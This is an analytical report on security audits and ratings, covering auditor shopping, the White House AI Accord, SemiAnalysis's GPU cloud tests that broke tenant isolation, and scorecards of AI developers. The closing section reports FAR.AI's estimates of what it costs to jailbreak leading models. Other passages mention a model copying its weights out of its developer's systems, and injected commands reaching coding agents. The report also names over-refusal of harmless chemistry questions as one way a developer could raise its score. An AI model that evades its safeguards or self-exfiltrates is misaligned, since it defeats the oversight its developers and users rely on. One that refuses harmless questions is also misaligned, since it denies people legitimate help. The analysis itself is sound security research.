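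Security seals have performed poorly too. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem and colleagues examined ten companies that scanned websites and sold them seals. The researchers set up a vulnerable online shop, and even the best scan found fewer than half of the shop's known flaws. They also got permission to attack nine websites that displayed a seal, and found serious flaws in seven. A seal can even help attackers, because if it disappears from a site, they can infer that the latest scan found something.

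### Who pays the auditor

A company that dislikes one auditor's findings can often go to another. Suppose 500 careful and 500 careless companies want a certificate, and each auditor independently passes 95% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones. If each company gets one attempt, 475 careful and 250 careless companies pass, so 34% of certified companies are careless. If each company can try up to three auditors and keep its failures secret, nearly all the careful companies pass, but so do about 438 of the careless ones. Then 47% of certified companies are careless, compared with 50% of all applicants, so a certificate is almost no evidence that a company is careful.

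All the auditors in this example are honest. The example does assume that they reach their verdicts independently, but a company with an obvious fault would probably fail all three audits. Auditors also compete for clients, so one who becomes known for failing them may lose business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't.

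Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a dispute that began in 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The business magazine Inc. reported that the accusations included identical audit reports for different clients. Delve disputes the claims and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates.

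Similar wording alone would prove little, because companies with similar controls can reasonably describe them in similar words. Whether an auditor tested each company's controls matters more, but a customer with a single report can't easily find that out. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, sees a wider gap between such documents and a supplier's actual practices. Even customers who acted in good faith can't ignore that gap because, IANS warns, companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable.

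### Checking controls by machine

Some newer schemes try to replace samples and written descriptions with automatic checks. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies, launched a redesign called 20x in 2025. Its older process relied on providers' long written descriptions of their controls. Under 20x, a provider shows that it meets a list of "key security indicators" and supplies machine-readable evidence, much of it generated automatically from its own systems.

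In the example of the 200 people who left, a program could compare the list of leavers with the list of active accounts every night. It would find the one forgotten account that a sample of 25 would probably miss. The checks would also continue after the audit, so the provider couldn't clean up its accounts for one date and then stop.

But a program checks only the systems that someone has connected to it. If the company leaves a server off the list, by mistake or on purpose, the program can report that every listed server is up to date even though the missing one hasn't been updated in years. An assessor still needs to check both the inventory and the program, ideally by looking for machines that aren't on the list.

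Similar efforts exist for AI products. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new offering from the AICPA and the AI assurance company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Assessors repeat the tests every quarter. The offering comes closer to an attempt to make the product fail than an ordinary SOC 2 examination does, but it tests the agent's behaviour, not the security of the developer's weights.

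### What stricter checks of AI developers could look like

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven security compliance regimes in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that four elements matter: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way of verifying compliance, and enforcement. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

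The payment card scheme fits this finding. It has a detailed standard and a serious penalty, since a shop can lose its account with the bank. But verification is weak for most shops, so a shop can keep its account without meeting the standard.

Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes for AI developers and a fourth option with no formal regime. The last column of the table gives their own judgement of how much security each would achieve.

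| Option | Verification | Penalties | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | Audits, inspections in person, government penetration tests, incident reports, quarterly risk reports, protected whistleblowing | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High |
| Approval for government use | Audits by a third party, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of approval | Medium |
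| Certification run by the industry | Audits by a third party, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | No formal verification | None | Low |

Only the first option includes attacks on the developer's systems by government testers. That option would also cover every developer above a risk threshold, while a company could avoid the second by not selling to the government. But the first would burden the industry more. Mitch and colleagues think an industry scheme might set weaker requirements to attract members, although companies may also take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

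These ratings are informed guesses, since none of the regimes exists yet for AI developers. The ranking is plausible mainly because a developer that hires its own assessor can negotiate the scope, but it would have much less influence over a government team with legal authority to inspect it. The team would still need enough skilled people, and a test announced far in advance would give the developer time to prepare.

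The industry option may be the closest to happening. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. As described, the body would test models but might not inspect the developers' security.

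### The White House Accord

Six companies have already promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which signed as part of SpaceX) and OpenAI's president joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

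- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

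It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

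A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will presumably use, so the two may agree on the scope of the work before anyone has decided what counts as passing. As Stan notes, there is also no date by which an auditor must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells this kind of assessment, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help a developer design its controls and then be hired to judge them. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai has a commercial interest in rules that favour established assessors, but the payment card scanners show that the worry is realistic, and those scanners at least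 had a common standard and an approval process.

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope matters because "safety" is such a broad term. The Accord's controls cover how models behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the danger that a model breaks into other systems. An auditor could examine all of that thoroughly without checking whether an outsider could copy the weights.

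Finding capable auditors may be difficult even with clear rules. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who can examine evidence and internal controls. An accounting firm with long experience of SOC 2 may have only the assurance expertise.

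It is also unclear how much the public will learn. The auditors are to report to a committee of the company's own board, and the roadmap is the only dated commitment that involves an announcement. A customer or rater may learn that a developer has hired an auditor without seeing what the auditor examined or found. A scorecard that awarded points for hiring an auditor would give a superficial audit the same credit as a thorough one.

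## What happened when GPU clouds were rated?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, rates GPU clouds under a system called ClusterMAX. It gives the clouds credit for audit certificates, but its staff also log in to their machines and test them. The rating has prompted some providers to patch serious flaws, and it has also given suppliers a medal to use in their marketing. The testers found that a product named in their own security criteria can leave customers exposed if a provider sets it up badly.

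### What a medal covers

*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 providers in November 2025, up from 26 in the first round that March. The ten criteria were security, lifecycle (how easily a customer can set up and expand a cluster), orchestration (the software that assigns work to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 1 Platinum, 5 Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze providers. The others got no medal, either because they did not meet the standard or because SemiAnalysis could not test them.

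SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* gives no weights for the ten criteria and describes the rating as relative to other providers. A Gold provider is therefore better overall than most others, but it isn't necessarily secure enough for a particular customer.

In 2025 the security part consisted of four questions:

- Does the company have an attestation such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001?
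- Does it have the further certificates it needs to sell around the world?
- Does the network between its GPU servers keep customers apart?
- Are its drivers and firmware up to date, and how does it find out about new flaws and patch them?

Half of these questions are requests for documents. Nanos and colleagues say they can't audit the internal practices of every provider they track, so they require at least an attestation. They accept even a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers a single date. A provider without an attestation can end up in the "Underperforming" tier.

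SemiAnalysis has since made the list much longer. *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, from vCluster, a software supplier, reproduces 19 security items. One covers isolation between customers, five cover known flaws in container software, five cover the network, and the other eight are mostly about certificates and penetration tests. One of those eight checks whether the SOC 2 audit and the penetration test include the high-speed network between GPU servers, which is a sensible response to certificates with a narrow scope.

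SemiAnalysis's medals combine security with price, support and speed. Security accounts for 19 of the roughly 140 items on the list. SemiAnalysis doesn't simply add up the items, but if every item counted equally, a provider could fail all 19 and still meet about 86% of the list.

Some of these conflict with security. Nanos and colleagues praise CoreWeave, the only Platinum provider in 2025, for strict isolation between customers and continuous audits. But they also complain that its restrictions are too tight for many advanced users, who can't use some performance tools by default. A provider that loosened such restrictions might please customers and the rater but become easier to attack.

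### Forty days to prepare

SemiAnalysis sent its criteria to the providers on 6 August 2025 and stopped testing on 15 September. Nanos and colleagues believe many providers delayed handing over their test clusters for weeks while they rushed to build what the criteria required. Some tried to install Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on a cluster, for the first time about a week before the handover. Others patched critical security flaws that SemiAnalysis had just told them about.

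The patches were real repairs if the providers also applied them to paying customers' machines, even if the test was their only reason for patching. Installing Slurm for the first time has little to do with security. It helps customers if the provider then offers Slurm to them, but it is cosmetic if Slurm exists only on the test cluster.

A tester who sees only the test cluster can't tell which of these happened. Nanos and colleagues therefore marked down providers with long delays, and used interviews with more than 140 cloud users to distinguish what providers already offered from what they only planned.

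The suspected gaming in this round involved network speed, not security. Some providers, such as STN, reached 10 gigabits per second in both directions on a standard speed test, where the medians were about 4.5 for downloads and 2.8 for uploads. But they downloaded real files slowly. Nanos and colleagues took this as a sign that the providers managed their traffic to do well on the test.

STN's good speed test and slow download could have an innocent explanation, because a real download also depends on the connection to the particular website and on how fast the machine can write to its disk. SemiAnalysis also timed real downloads and gave STN a Bronze, so the speed test didn't win it a high medal.

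Tests of real work are harder to game because the easiest way to pass is often to do the work well. One test timed the download of a 22-gigabyte software package that many AI developers use. CoreWeave finished in under 10 seconds because it keeps a local copy, while many Bronze providers took more than four minutes. The local copy also saves time for every customer who needs the package.

SemiAnalysis also offers a free program that checks whether a cluster's software is recent enough to have no known serious flaws. Providers can run it before a test, which is mostly useful because they pass by installing the fixes. But the program covers only a small part of what the testers look at, and a provider could update only the cluster being tested.

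A rater could get around most of this preparation by renting machines under another name. At $3 per GPU per hour, four servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $11,500 for five days, roughly the length of a ClusterMAX test in 2025. A research firm could afford that, but renting this way wouldn't work everywhere. CoreWeave, for example, rarely accepts short rentals.

When Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the IP addresses of the machines they were using, those of several smaller providers belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. The security of such a machine depends partly on the larger company, so even a careful test may measure a company the rating doesn't name. A web host's abuse record similarly depends partly on its resellers.

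### What one customer could see of another

A GPU cloud can give each customer whole servers or let several customers share one. Customers who share a server may each get a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or a container, which is a weaker barrier because it packages a program but uses the same operating system as the server's other containers. In 2025 Nanos and colleagues used a publicly known flaw to break out of a container at more than a dozen providers that had not installed the fix.

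SemiAnalysis went further between April and July 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report on 32 clusters at 25 providers. ("Neoclouds" are the newer, specialised GPU clouds.) Earlier rounds had mostly checked whether software was up to date, while these tests grew into full security audits. The testers looked only for configuration mistakes and for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. They still managed to do the following:

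- see information about other customers on shared networks, storage and dashboards
- break out of containers and virtual machines and take control of the server underneath
- read other customers' data, including at services that sell access to AI models
- at one provider, run programs in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own

An outside-in rating would miss most of these problems, because the tester has to be a customer to find them. A SOC 2 auditor could look for them but might not.

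One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that also showed another customer's machine. The testers reported this, then found that the dashboard separated customers' data only in the display. The dashboard's access key could read logs and measurements for every customer, among them banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The data included project names and how busy each customer's GPUs were. Fixing the display would have satisfied a rater who checked nothing else.

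Two other cases involved InfiniBand, a high-speed network that links GPU servers and relies on security keys to keep customers apart. On one cluster, the provider had left a default setting active, which let the testers see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On another, one key was missing and a different one was wrong. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four couldn't reach one another.

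The provider of that second cluster said it had not finished preparing the machines for normal use, and blamed the missing key on the rush to supply them for the test. If so, the announced test made the cluster less secure than the ones customers get, and a rating based on it would be too harsh. But customers also want their machines quickly, and a provider that gives a tester an unfinished cluster might give customers one too.

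Results also varied within a single company. Microsoft's Azure, which held a Gold medal at the time, had up-to-date container software in its service for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. But the Nvidia driver was out of date both there and in Azure's Slurm service. Nanos and colleagues describe the security results of the two environments as very different. Because the medal covers the whole company, customers can't use it to determine which result applies to the service they plan to rent.

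Checks of software versions have a similar limit. At several providers, the testers again used the 2025 flaw to break out of a container, but they were still inside a virtual machine, which they did not try to escape. A version check would give the same result for these providers as for one that separates customers with containers alone, even though the virtual machines gave their customers more protection.

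The tests show that serious failures of tenant isolation occur at working GPU clouds, but not how common they are, because Nanos and colleagues mostly describe single cases without saying how many of the 25 providers had each flaw. They also don't name most of the providers, so a customer can't use the findings to choose between them.

The largest AI developers rely on such ratings less than other customers do. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers rent whole servers and generally let the cloud's staff view the systems but not change them. Smaller customers depend more on the cloud's own barriers because they are more likely to share servers and have less power to negotiate.

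### The product with its name in the criteria

Kubernetes lets an operator divide a cluster into "namespaces", one for each customer. *Understanding Multi-tenancy* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, explains that namespaces group things but provide no isolation by themselves. The product vCluster gives each customer a separate control plane, the part of Kubernetes that takes commands and decides what runs where. But its maker, also called vCluster, says that customers' programs still run directly on the provider's machines. The customers' protection therefore depends on who shares those machines.

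One of the 19 security items in ClusterMAX reads "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". The company that makes vCluster uses this item in its marketing. In a post titled *ClusterMAX Named vCluster as a Security Requirement*, vCluster (2026) tells providers that its users start an evaluation with the hardest security criterion already met. Its guide to reaching Gold in 90 days says that a cloud running its software meets the criterion "by name". The company says its products cover 9 of the 19 security items.

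The guide also warns that sharing machines is suitable for teams inside one organisation but not for selling computing power to outside customers, who should each have their own machines.

Nanos and colleagues found that one of the providers tested in 2026 used vCluster with shared machines, which the product's documentation warns against. The other software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, and the network rules didn't keep customers apart. The testers could see details of other customers' systems. They also found three possible ways to steal those customers' credentials and run programs in their environments, and got one working in an afternoon.

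One of the exposed customers sold access to AI models. Another customer on the same cluster could have read what the seller's users typed, and might have been able to change the answers they received. Altered answers would be especially dangerous for people using coding agents, because they could contain a command that the agent then runs on the user's computer.

Having vCluster installed is only an indicator of isolation, because the protection depends on how the provider sets it up. In this case, a rater who checked only that it was installed would have given credit for isolation that didn't exist.

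This doesn't mean the provider was gaming the rating, because its software was so old that it may have built the system before ClusterMAX began in March 2025. SemiAnalysis also caught the problem, and the criterion requires isolation, not just a product. The danger is greater when a buyer reads "by name" literally or a rater works from a questionnaire.

Most of what vCluster recommends would make a cloud safer, including automatic network separation and dedicated machines for each customer. But a provider that followed the guide's timetable literally might spend weeks selling shared machines to outside customers while its security score was already rising. The timetable moves the first customers to the new platform by day 30, when vCluster expects the score to have visibly improved, and sets up dedicated machines between days 30 and 60. Elsewhere the guide says dedicated machines can be ready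 within the first month, and the plan includes an extra barrier against container escapes from the start.

SemiAnalysis could reduce this risk by describing the result it wants instead of naming a product. For example, the criterion could require that no customer can see or reach another customer's machines, which the testers checked in 2026.

### Repairs, and a request to remove a finding

Nanos and colleagues told every provider in the 2026 tests what they had found and how to fix it, and gave them 90 days to do so before publication. All of the providers met the deadline. SemiAnalysis checked some of the repairs itself and relied on the providers' written confirmation for the rest.

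Some providers fixed their flaws much faster than others. The provider whose systems exposed the intelligence agency's information fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix. The provider that had misused vCluster took months and needed several reminders. When providers were slow or confrontational, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors about the flaws, which put contracts at risk and was probably a stronger threat than the loss of a medal.

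SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that when it tested another provider in 2025, the provider's network let the testers see machines they shouldn't have seen. The provider's marketing team asked twice to have the sentence removed or softened, arguing that the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test from December to November.

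The marketing team was right that timing mattered. If the engineers had fixed the keys, people choosing a cloud in April 2026 needed to know that, and a note with the date of the repair would have been enough. Removing the finding would also have hidden that the provider had handed over a cluster with poor isolation, which is useful to customers who want to know how carefully a provider sets up new clusters.

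### ClusterMAX 3.0

In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.1* added four newly tested providers to the Bronze tier without retesting the others. The next full round came in September, when Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) covered 77 providers in *ClusterMAX 3.0*. They gave medals to only 19, about 25%, compared with 44% in the 2025 round. They also added a "Participation Ribbon" tier below Bronze for 15 providers that they think do the bare minimum.

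The top of the ranking changed considerably in ten months.

| Provider | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Platinum |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold |
| Azure | Gold | Silver |
| Crusoe | Gold | Bronze |
| Fluidstack | Gold | Unavailable |
| Google Cloud | Silver | Gold |

Only three of the six providers rated Gold or Platinum in 2025 were still in the top two tiers. SemiAnalysis uses "Unavailable" for providers it can't test, for instance because they have sold all their capacity, so Fluidstack's rating is not a judgment of its security. But Fluidstack had called its Gold medal an "accreditation", and a customer might expect an accreditation to last longer than ten months.

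Security is still one of ten criteria. Nanos and colleagues list it among the main trends of the round, and the security testing is much more thorough than it was in 2025. However, in their summary of the results, they don't state how much weight security carries or link any provider's rise or fall to a security finding, even though Azure dropped a tier after the testers had found its outdated driver.

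A relative rating that gets stricter each round makes one-off preparation less useful, because a provider that doesn't improve will eventually lose its medal. It also makes the medals a poor record of progress, because a provider may drop from Gold to Bronze if it gets worse, its competitors improve, or SemiAnalysis raises its standards.

### Who gains from the medals

A high rating can be worth a lot of money. Nanos and colleagues estimate that CoreWeave can charge roughly 10% to 15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors. At a base price of $3 per GPU-hour, that adds $2.7 million to $4 million a year for a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Much of this premium presumably reflects reliability and support, which customers would pay for without the rating. But CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* shows that the company also advertises its rating.

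Suppliers also use ClusterMAX in their advertising. Hedgehog, which sells networking products, tells clouds which tier they can aim for with its technology and how much yearly revenue that could bring. Cisco (2026) lists ClusterMAX next to SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as something its products help a cloud comply with. A more valuable score encourages both real work and shortcuts, as in the model with two kinds of effort.

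SemiAnalysis has its own commercial interests because it sells subscriptions, market data and consulting to customers that include large GPU buyers and investors. In the first round, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, stated that nothing clients pay the firm is directly or indirectly related to the ratings. They did not disclose in that statement whether any of the rated clouds are clients.

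Dylan Patel, who founded and runs SemiAnalysis, also congratulated CoreWeave in CoreWeave's press release about its second Platinum rating. The publicity benefits CoreWeave and makes SemiAnalysis's ratings better known, but it isn't evidence that the rating was biased.

SemiAnalysis's treatment of highly rated companies is some evidence of its independence. It published Azure's failed driver check while Azure still had a Gold medal, and it later lowered the ratings of both Azure and Crusoe. Unlike an auditor, it also doesn't depend on cloud providers to hire it.

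SemiAnalysis needs cloud providers to supply clusters for its longer tests, so a provider that expects a bad result could say it has no machines to spare. It would then probably be listed as "Unavailable", along with providers that really have sold out. That rating looks better than "Underperforming".

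## What do existing scorecards of AI developers measure?

SemiAnalysis's testers log in to GPU clouds and try to get past the barriers between customers. Four recent ratings of AI developers include no comparable test of how well a developer protects its model weights. Three mainly score what companies publish or promise. The fourth tests a finished model's safeguards by measuring how hard it is to get dangerous help from the model, which provides little information about the security of the developer's own systems.

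### Nine companies, seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. The institute can't verify most of what companies say about themselves, so it assumes their official reports are true.

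Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company one grade, from A+ to F, for each domain they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator in a domain should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Closest it comes to information security |
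|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | Payments to outsiders who report flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | User privacy, and whether the weights are public |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | Written plans for controlling access to models |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | Monitoring of models used inside the company |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | Reporting of serious incidents |

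Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, and the institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table of results but a C+ in the text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so whether its grade fell depends on whether 2.28 is rounded up to 2.3.

### Where information security comes in

None of the six domains deals mainly with information security. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what developers spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. It instead looks at how developers assess the cyber risks of their models, such as whether a model could help someone attack other people's systems.

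For six of the nine companies, the reviewers' evidence sheets contain the easily misread phrase "Frontier model weights protected". In context, this means only that the company hasn't published the weights of its best model. The indicator covers whether users could strip out a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is much easier once they have the weights. The phrase provides no evidence about how well the company could protect the weights from theft.

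The indicator on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, favours programmes that cover a model's behaviour. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour but pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, such as faulty logins and exposed data. The indicator gives less credit for covering these flaws, even though a thief might well use one to reach the model's weights.

The closest match is an indicator called risk treatment, which covers containment (controlling who can access a model), safeguards and evidence of safety. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, matches dangerous capabilities to levels on RAND's security scale, and recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. It adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures that RAND lists. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented everything the framework required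 so far. Reviewers considered the company's plan sound but criticized the lack of any audit that could confirm its implementation.

The survey adds little on security because its four sections cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices. OpenAI used an optional box at the end to describe its security work, mentioning a bug bounty, a policy for people who report flaws and a programme of research grants. None of these shows how hard it would be to steal the model weights.

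### Points for signing

On its website, the Future of Life Institute suggests how companies can raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions would require real changes, such as no longer letting OpenAI's leaders overrule its safety advisers. Others mainly require a document, such as a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. None mentions protecting model weights.

Companies can probably gain points most easily by joining voluntary schemes. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern such schemes, including the institute's own survey and a statement against building superintelligence that the institute lists among its projects. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally and scored each from 0 to 4, a company that went from zero to full marks on those five would gain 2 points in the domain and 0.33 overall, enough to move from a D to a D+. By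 the same arithmetic, a perfect written plan for containment would add at most about 0.06 to the overall score, because containment is one part of one of the four indicators in its domain.

Reviewers don't have to weight indicators equally, and they seem to have given signatures little credit. DeepSeek and Mistral had signed general safety commitments but published no framework of their own, and both got an F for safety frameworks. Signing can also lead to real work. For example, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to define which attackers their security should withstand.

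The reviewers also considered companies' conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it. There is no comparable public evidence of how companies follow their policies on protecting model weights.

### Does a zero mean bad practice or silence?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on whether they kept eight voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect unreleased model weights. The researchers split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitment's own wording, for a total of 30. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled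 the rest by discussion.

A company got a point for each part of its promise that it had kept, as shown by documents it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score, 83%, while Apple had the lowest, 13%. The average was 52% overall but only 17% for weight security, on which eleven companies scored zero.

Weight security has three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon earned one each. These points are too few to establish that OpenAI guards its weights better than Google does.

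A zero means the researchers found no public document that was good enough. The company may have poor security, or it may have good security that it doesn't discuss publicly. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The researchers may also have missed a document, since companies often put such pages deep in their websites or take them down.

Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to earn the point for insider threats. Suppose ten of them have a programme to detect such threats, but only Anthropic says so publicly. Nine companies with a programme would then score zero, and the scores would be the same as if only Anthropic had one.

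A zero for bug bounties is more informative, because a bounty usually works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to encourage outside reports of flaws. If a research team looking for a company's bounty can't find it, many of the people the bounty is meant to attract probably can't either.

Some of the zeros for weight security may not matter much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for companies that largely don't develop models. Those companies could still score zero, even though companies that generate no audio or images got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. All 8 points for weight security went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Its six members averaged 44%. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models,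 was the only member to score zero.

A company can gain points most easily by describing something it already does. OpenAI and Microsoft each earned two points after describing a secure environment for research and controls on access. A company that has both but hasn't disclosed them could raise its weight security score from 0% to 67% by publishing a good description. That would correct a misleading score, and it would be gaming only if the description overstated the company's security.

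Vague descriptions did not always earn a point. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as proof that it had kept its promise, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers did give credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

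### Scoring a promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only written commitments. It covered the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published to explain how they plan to identify and manage catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning for every score, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

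Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The assessment covers security under risk treatment, where a framework should describe the controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. The median for risk treatment was 21%, but that score also covers safeguards, evidence of safety and monitoring.

Commitments score higher if an outsider could check them. For example, a framework might state that once a model can give real help with a biological weapon, the company must be able to stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing the weights, and must pause development until it can. Most of the frameworks were much vaguer. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and often contained promises to develop unspecified protections.

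Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not follow their frameworks, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company with excellent security and a two-page framework could therefore score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework.

The easiest way to raise this score is to copy from other companies' frameworks. A framework that matched the best existing score on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. A policy team could write one without changing any of the company's protections.

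The law may make such copying expensive. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised strong protection for its model weights without providing it would take a legal risk. But the fines also discourage honest companies from making the precise commitments that the rating rewards, because cautious lawyers might prefer vague wording even if it lowers the score.

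The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence in its own assessment of safety frameworks, though the institute's reviewers chose the grades. Anthropic came first in both assessments, but because of this overlap the second result only weakly confirms the first.

### The price of getting past the safeguards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tests the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would need to spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models. The testers used software to generate a wide range of attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts under the same conditions for each model. The harmful requests covered dangers such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

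FAR.AI counts only reusable attacks, meaning those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The score is the estimated cost of finding such an attack with FAR.AI's tools, so a higher figure means stronger safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a reusable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
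| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably above $14,000 |

In a simplified model, if each attack costs *c* to try and a fraction *p* of attacks work, an attacker spends *c*/*p* on average to find one that works. At $1 a try, a figure of $58 would mean that about 1 in 58 attacks works.

If every attack fails, the tester can only estimate how rare a successful one must be. Suppose 1,000 attacks fail at $1 each. If 0.3% of attacks worked, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no success, so *p* is probably below 0.3% and the expected cost is probably above $333. If 10,000 attacks all fail, the estimate rises to more than $3,330, although the model hasn't changed. A result such as "above $14,000" therefore partly reflects how much testing the rater did. The two models with that result could also differ a great deal.

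Only the first person to find the attack bears the cost, because the attack is reusable and the finder can pass it on. The figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of reusable attacks about tenfold.

FAR.AI stresses that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". The testers used only a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back, so a model that withstood the attacks they ran may still fail against others. Holding attacks back also makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test.

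The easiest way to improve this score is probably to block only the well-known techniques in FAR.AI's published minimum standard. Even that would give some protection, because a low-effort attacker is likely to try those techniques. A developer could also make its model refuse far more questions, including harmless ones from chemistry students. That would make dangerous help harder to get, so the improvement would be real, but the dollar figure wouldn't reflect the help those students lost.

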